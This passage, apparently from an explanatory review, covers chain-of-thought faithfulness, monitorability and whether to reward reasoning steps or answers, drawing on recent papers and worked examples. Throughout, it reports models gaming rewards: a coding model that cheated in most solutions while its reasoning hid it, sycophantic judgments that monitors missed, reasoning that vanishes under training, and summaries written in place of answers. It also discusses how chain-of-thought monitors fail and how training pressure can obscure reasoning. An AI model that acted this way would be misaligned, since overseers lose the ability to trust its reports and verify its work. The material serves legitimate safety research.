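A model can also stop writing its steps altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions. The training answers included short explanations but not the separate reasoning section these models normally write first. During training, they counted how often each model still produced a complete, non-empty reasoning section.

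On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped doing so entirely, even as their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The researchers call this *reasoning-trace collapse*. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the training had gone well.

The damage also spread to other subjects. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote complete reasoning for only 60% of a set of school maths problems. It solved 98% of those but only 80% of the whole set, which implies about 53% of the rest. This gap may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because the model may have skipped it on harder problems.

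Twist and colleagues reduced the problem by adding an empty reasoning section to each training example and leaving it out of the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for leaving the section blank. This helped three of the models considerably. Training on reasoning written by GPT-5 mini worked very well for a Llama model, but Olmo-3-7B trained this way wrote complete reasoning for only 22% of the maths problems. Each test used only 256 questions, and the researchers averaged results over only two training runs.

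Developers who mix plain diagnosis questions into their training, as Ru and colleagues did for skin disease, should therefore count how often the model still writes its steps. A complete set of steps may be false or irrelevant, so developers still need to run the other tests after this count.

### Whether a reader can use the steps

Even if the answer depends on the steps, a reader may not be able to use them to judge the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one of these properties doesn't establish the other, and illustrate this with two case studies.

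In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with stating that it had found a flaw. Removing this pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer.

Three other models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Two people with the same information agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible. The three models may have been poor judges of the reasoning, so their failure doesn't show that it was unfaithful.

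In the second study, the researchers added a claim that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, favoured a wrong answer. A monitor correctly judged whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But anyone could have done the same by checking whether the model gave the expert's answer, so the written steps may have contributed nothing, and the perfect score is not evidence that they were faithful. The researchers also tried seven ways to locate the claim's influence inside the model, and none succeeded.

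Li, Ma and colleagues want researchers to state which property they tested, what text they examined, and which connections they only assumed. Editing the written findings of a skin-disease model can show whether its diagnosis depends on them. A developer would have to test doctors before claiming that they can catch the model's errors by reading the findings.

A more direct test of whether the steps are informative is to use them to predict the model's answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a hint to a question and record the model's answer with and without the hint. A second model reads the reasoning written with the hint and predicts the answer given without the hint. It also makes this prediction after seeing only the answer given with the hint, and comparing the two predictions shows how much the reasoning helps.

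Hase and Potts then train the first model to write reasoning that leads to correct predictions. When its reasoning is misleading, the model rewrites it, for example by saying that it followed the user's opinion. The training doesn't try to stop the model from following hints. On a set of logic questions, the second model went from detecting 12% of hint-driven answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The first model's accuracy usually fell by only one or two percentage points.

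The improvement was narrow, however. When the researchers changed the question in more ordinary ways, predictions improved by only about two percentage points. The training also did little for hints *against* an answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines detection with avoiding false alarms, scores rose from 53 to 57 for these hints and from 34 to 72 for hints in favour. Larger models gained more from the training, but before it they were not reliably easier to predict than smaller ones.

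An overseer could use the same test on the 100 skin lesions. One dermatologist would read the model's steps and predict what the model would answer if the veil were removed from the image. A second would try to predict this from the model's original diagnosis alone. If both predicted equally well, the steps would not have helped the first dermatologist predict the model's behaviour.

### Experts' explanations can be unfaithful too

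Dermatologists also give reasons that don't describe how they recognise a melanoma, and the inventors of the ABCD mnemonic knew this. It may therefore seem unfair to expect a model's written steps to describe how it reaches its answer.

The objection is right that an unfaithful account can still be useful if a reader can check its claims against the image. Suppose Model D reports a blue-whitish veil in the upper left of the lesion. The model would nearly always give the same answer without the veil, but a doctor can look for it there. If the veil is there, it is evidence of melanoma that doesn't depend on trusting the model. If not, the doctor has a reason to doubt the report.

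The claim must be specific enough to be proved wrong, and "a worrying overall pattern" is too vague for that. The reader also needs the skill to check it. In the study of computer code, all three monitors accepted a fluent explanation of a security flaw, but human reviewers found that the flaw it described couldn't exist.

Checking the model's claims can't reveal what it left out. If Model D relies on ink marks but never mentions them, a doctor could confirm every feature in its report and still not know that its answer would change if someone wiped off the ink.

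Careful birdwatchers also name a bird before checking its field marks, but they change their minds if the marks don't match. Model D nearly always keeps its answer even when the veil is missing from the image, so the doctor has to decide whether to reject the answer.

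## Rewarding the steps, the answer or both

If a model still answers "melanoma" after the veil is removed from the image, its developer can train it further, but must first decide what to reward. Scoring the features as well as the diagnosis may help, but it can also teach the model to write whatever steps earn a high score. Researchers disagree about when the benefit is worth that risk.

### The case for scoring steps

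Ought argued in 2022 that some important tasks have no outcomes to score. It isn't practical to wait thirty years to grade a thirty-year forecast, but people can judge whether the forecaster reasoned well. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

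Ought also argues that it is safer for people to judge each step on its merits, because this leaves no outcome measure to exploit. A capable system that developers train on an outcome measure may find ways to raise it without doing what they wanted. But a model can also exploit a score for steps, which weakens the argument.

A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that scoring steps could improve answers too. OpenAI used 800,000 human labels on the steps of maths solutions to train a reward model, which scores solutions, and trained another on final answers alone. A language model then generated many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps selected a correct solution for 78% of the problems. It outperformed the other regardless of how many solutions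 there were to choose from, and its lead grew as that number increased.

OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The 78% is now only of historical interest, since current models solve far harder problems. The experiment tested how well the reward models choose between finished solutions, which is different from rewarding a model's steps during training. OpenAI said it was unknown whether the result would extend beyond maths. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of supervision.

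### The case for scoring answers

A human procedure may hold a model back. Ought concedes that early systems for vision and language had more structure, and that much better systems trained end to end on results have replaced them. Dermatologists' scoring rules gave more false alarms than their freer judgment, so a model rewarded only for following such a rule might do no better than the rule.

Labels for steps are also expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper substitute, in which the model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If seven of eight attempts continuing from "one tail fin" end in the right name, the step scores 0.875. But the score measures how often that model reaches the right answer from the step, not whether the step is true. A model that recognises the aircraft from the photograph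 might succeed just as often after wrongly writing "two engines".

Finally, right answers can expose mistakes in the procedure itself. The Army circular's F-35 page contains an error, which a reward for matching the page would reinforce and a reward for the right name would discourage.

### What Jia and colleagues proved

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model learns only modestly faster from a score for every step than from one score at the end.

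Jia and colleagues consider a model that takes H steps and earns a reward for each. Process data includes every reward, while outcome data includes only the total. They estimate the step rewards from outcome data by finding the ones whose sums best fit the recorded totals, much as a shopper could work out item prices from enough receipts that show only totals. An ordinary learning method can then use these estimates as if they were real step rewards.

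A policy is a way of choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated average reward of any policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy makes a given choice in a given situation to how often the old policy did.

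C compares single choices rather than whole sequences. Suppose the old policy picked between two options at random at each of ten steps, and the new one always picks the first. The new policy picks that option twice as often at each step, so C is 2. The whole sequence is 1,024 times as common, and earlier analyses often depended on that much larger number.

The result needs several assumptions:

- One fixed policy produced all the attempts in advance, independently of each other.
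- The total is the sum of the step rewards, and the true reward function is among those under consideration.
- C isn't too large.
- "No harder" ignores factors that grow as a power of H. Going from five steps to ten multiplies the number of attempts the formula calls for by eight.

These assumptions fit language models poorly. Jia and colleagues note that when each step is a token, the "situation" is usually all the text so far, so C grows to the ratio for whole sequences. Learning from step scores has the same problem, so this doesn't favour either kind of feedback, but it makes the guarantee a weak guide to practice. Most reinforcement learning for language models also has the model generate new attempts as it learns. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a fundamental gap between the two kinds of feedback.

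A problem in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) helps explain why learning from outcomes alone can take many more attempts. At each step, one of two actions earns more, but the learner sees only an all-or-nothing result at the end. With ten steps and a gap of 0.5 between the two actions, choosing the better one at a single step raises the chance of success by five percentage points. The learner would need more than a thousand attempts to detect that difference reliably. If it saw a score for each step, it would identify the better action almost at once.

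Jia and colleagues also examined step scores based on a model's chance of success, as in the method of repeated attempts. They proved that rewarding the *change* in that chance preserves the best policy, but rewarding the chance itself may not. Suppose a model starts with a 0.5 chance of solving a problem and can use either of two methods, but usually gets the last step of the better one wrong.

| | Chance after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3, done properly | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
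|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Better method | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Adding up the chance of success at each step favours the routine method because it looks promising for longer. If we instead add up how much that chance changes at each step, the total is always the final chance minus the starting one, so it favours the method that works best.

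The theorem is about earning the total reward, so it doesn't show that outcome supervision produces true steps.

### Two reward rules for the same answers

Suppose a photograph of an F-16 shows all five items on a checklist: wings, engine, air intake, canopy and tail. The first rule gives the model one point for each item it mentions. The second gives one point for each description that is true of the photograph and five points for naming the aircraft correctly.

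| Answer | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: describes the engine, intake and tail correctly, says F-16 | 3 | 8 |
| B: describes all five items but gets three wrong, says F/A-18 | 5 | 2 |
| C: "I checked the wings, engine, intake, canopy and tail, and all fit an F-16" | 5 | 5 |
| D: describes all five items correctly, says F-16 | 5 | 10 |

Reinforcement learning often compares each score with the group's average, which is 4.5 under the first rule. Training would therefore make Answer A less likely, although everything in it is true. It would make the other three more likely by the same amount, even though Answer B is mostly false and Answer C contains nothing anyone could check. Under the second rule the average is 6.25, so training would make A and D more likely.

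The second rule neither rewards nor penalizes a false description, so a model that is only 20% sure of a feature gains by asserting it. Deducting a point for each false description would make a guess worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure. The rule also rewards true but useless remarks, such as noting the bubble canopy, which the F/A-18 also has. To avoid this, the developer could reward only distinguishing features.

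A harder problem is that a model could recognise an F-16 and then recite the rest of its card without looking at those parts of the photograph. For example, it could write that the aircraft has one engine because every F-16 does. To discourage this, the training set needs photographs in which some items are hidden, and the model should get a point for writing "not visible" for those items. Reciting is harder with skin lesions because two melanomas can have different features, but somebody then has to label the features of every image.

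### Rewards that a program can check

In chess, Kim and colleagues could avoid much of this labelling by having an engine check the claims. They call their method *verifiable process supervision*. The analyses that the model learns to imitate have a fixed format, so a simple program can find each claim. The reward is then

R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)

The first two terms score the format and the chosen move. Each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, such as whether a move captures a piece or how likely it is to win. A numerical claim earns full credit if it is close enough to the engine's figure, and less as the error grows. λ sets how much the claims count overall. The weights w shift during training towards the claims the model most often gets wrong, so that it doesn't earn most of its reward from easy ones.

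The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, another of the models they trained.

| Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Chosen move matches its own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

When rewarded for the move alone, the model also compared fewer moves. The average number of different candidates it analysed per position fell from 2.20 to 1.65, and it often repeated the same one. When it was rewarded for the claims, the average approached three.

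Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in grade-school maths with a much smaller model. Rewarding only the answer gave 76.0% accuracy, and the arithmetic was correct in 65.8% of the written calculations. Rewarding the calculations as well raised the share with correct arithmetic to 90.5% but left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.3%.

In both cases, the step rewards made the steps much more accurate without making the answers noticeably better. Some of the improvement in the steps is unsurprising, because the tests measured what the training rewarded. When the researchers compared two chess models of equal accuracy, three language models also rated the explanations from the one trained with verifiable process supervision higher, at 3.4 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the other model had never learned the format, which may explain part of its lower score.

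High consistency doesn't show that the estimates determine the move, so the developer would still need to edit the estimates and see whether the move changes.

### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

Most tasks have no equivalent of a chess engine, so some researchers ask another language model to mark each answer against a checklist. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, did this for 130,000 requests people had made to chatbots. For each request, a large model read several answers of varying quality and wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. It then scored new answers on each question, with help from small programs for exact requirements such as a word count. The researchers used pairs of these answers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring one.

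This was the only method in their comparison that improved results on all five tests. On FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. With Skywork, a leading reward model, that share fell to 69.5%. The paper's title still overstates the result a little, because Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests (44.8% against 36.2%).

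Checklists based on actual failures also worked better than checklists written from the request alone, which gave 72.8% on FollowBench.

In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, much like Answer C, which claims to have covered every item without describing any. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material. Marking was also slow, taking about four days on eight high-end processors.

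*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Its rubrics are checklists with a level of importance for each item, and a language model wrote most of them from a reference answer. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a medical test, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10. These gains are relative, not percentage points. The medical gain may be overstated, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

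In a further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench questions, they compared several sources of reward.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge helped, but most of it could come from a good answer instead of a handwritten rubric. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each question. Removing the importance levels did not lower the score (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them), but keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. This agrees with Dawes's finding that the choice of items matters more than their weights.

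Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of adding up points. One of their examples suggests why. The usual formula gives a patient's drug dose as 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. With the weights from their experiments, an answer that applied the formula to the patient's data and recommended 780 units would still earn about a third of the points. A judge rating the whole answer can fail it for the dangerous dose.

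Rubrics can also supplement a check of the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in maths solutions even when the final answer is correct.

### Rewarding reasoning for looking good

The checklists from Viswanathan's and Gunjal's teams mainly score what the user reads. Many researchers advise against applying such scores to the chain of thought that comes before it. If a judge rewards reasoning that looks careful and harmless, a model can raise its score by reasoning better or just by writing more acceptable text. This pressure can make the reasoning less informative, and the developer may not notice because the text looks better.

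In 2023, OpenAI said that one advantage of process supervision is that it trains a model to produce reasoning people endorse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead describes the chain of thought as a private space in which training doesn't punish a model for what it writes. The two positions are compatible if a developer rewards steps that are part of the answer and leaves a separate chain of thought unscored, but a developer can't both score the same text and leave it unscored.

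OpenAI tested monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations make a change, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor reading the chain of thought can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

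Monitoring a model's chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only its actions and answers in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability did not fall much during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, though two runs can't show what happens at larger scales. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether models were bending their judgments to please the user.

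OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slight loss of ability a *monitorability tax*. This result comes from maths, science and coding, where long reasoning helps. The tax might be higher for a small model that names birds better without reasoning.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

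Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) don't think leaving the chain of thought alone is enough. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they reward it for carrying information about the answer, without showing it to a monitor or judging whether it looks good.

For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer. The training program compares each answer's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all of them. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83, before an adjustment for the answer's length. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning adds no information about the answer beyond what was in the question.

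The method focuses on the least informative chains of thought. It also limits how much training can change the answer that follows from a given chain, which makes it harder for the model to give ordinary words private meanings.

In one test, the researchers started with a coding model that usually cheated and whose reasoning seldom revealed it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
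| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor detects | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Rewarding longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the gain. In another test, a model had become harder to monitor after learning to reason more briefly. The training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but recovered only 24% on competition maths. The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three collections of harmful requests, one monitor became 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the answer would be safe, with accuracy on safe and unsafe answers weighted equally.

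These results are encouraging, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how well the gains would persist under further training or attempts to evade the monitor.

Anwar and colleagues present their method as an addition to the practice of protecting reasoning from direct pressure. They and supporters of that practice oppose rewarding a chain of thought for satisfying a monitor, but they disagree about whether *any* reward should act on it. Someone who wants the chain of thought to stay private would worry that even a reward for information could change it in ways nobody intended. Anwar and colleagues would reply that ordinary training already changes it, for example when developers reward short reasoning, so leaving it unscored doesn't prevent changes. Their evidence makes that reply hard to dismiss, but it is too early to treat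 the method as a safe fix.

Anwar and colleagues' reward also can't replace checking features. A chain of thought that reads "this is an F-16" predicts the answer "F-16" very well but doesn't mention the wings. When they removed copied answers from the reasoning, monitorability barely changed, but they did not test image recognition.

### Choosing what to score and what to hold out

A reasonable design for a model that recognises things in images would have it produce a chain of thought, a short report of the features, and the name. The developer would score the name and the report, using feature labels from people who haven't seen the model's output. The name should be worth more than all the features together. In the F-16 example, the name and the full set of features were worth five points each, so a response with five true descriptions and the wrong name would score the same as Answer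 C. If the budget covers only some labels, the developer should label the features that distinguish the classes the model confuses.

The chain of thought would stay unscored, and no judge that awards points should see it. This avoids directly rewarding the model for reasoning that looks good, but it doesn't make the chain of thought a faithful record, since rewards for the report and the name can still influence it indirectly. If the developer wants to try Anwar and colleagues' method, they should apply it to a copy of the model and compare the copy with the original.

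Besides unfamiliar classes and images from new sources, the developer should hold out at least one feature. On a seven-point checklist, training could reward the model for describing six features and use the labels for the seventh only in testing. If the model gets better at describing the six but not the seventh, it has probably learned those particular items rather than a general habit of looking carefully. The test set also needs cases in which following the checklist gives the wrong answer, to show whether the reward for naming the class correctly can overcome a fault in the procedure.

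The developer should also keep one monitor out of training and use it rarely. Repeatedly picking the model version that scores best on that monitor selects for reasoning that satisfies it, even if the developer never uses its scores as a training reward.
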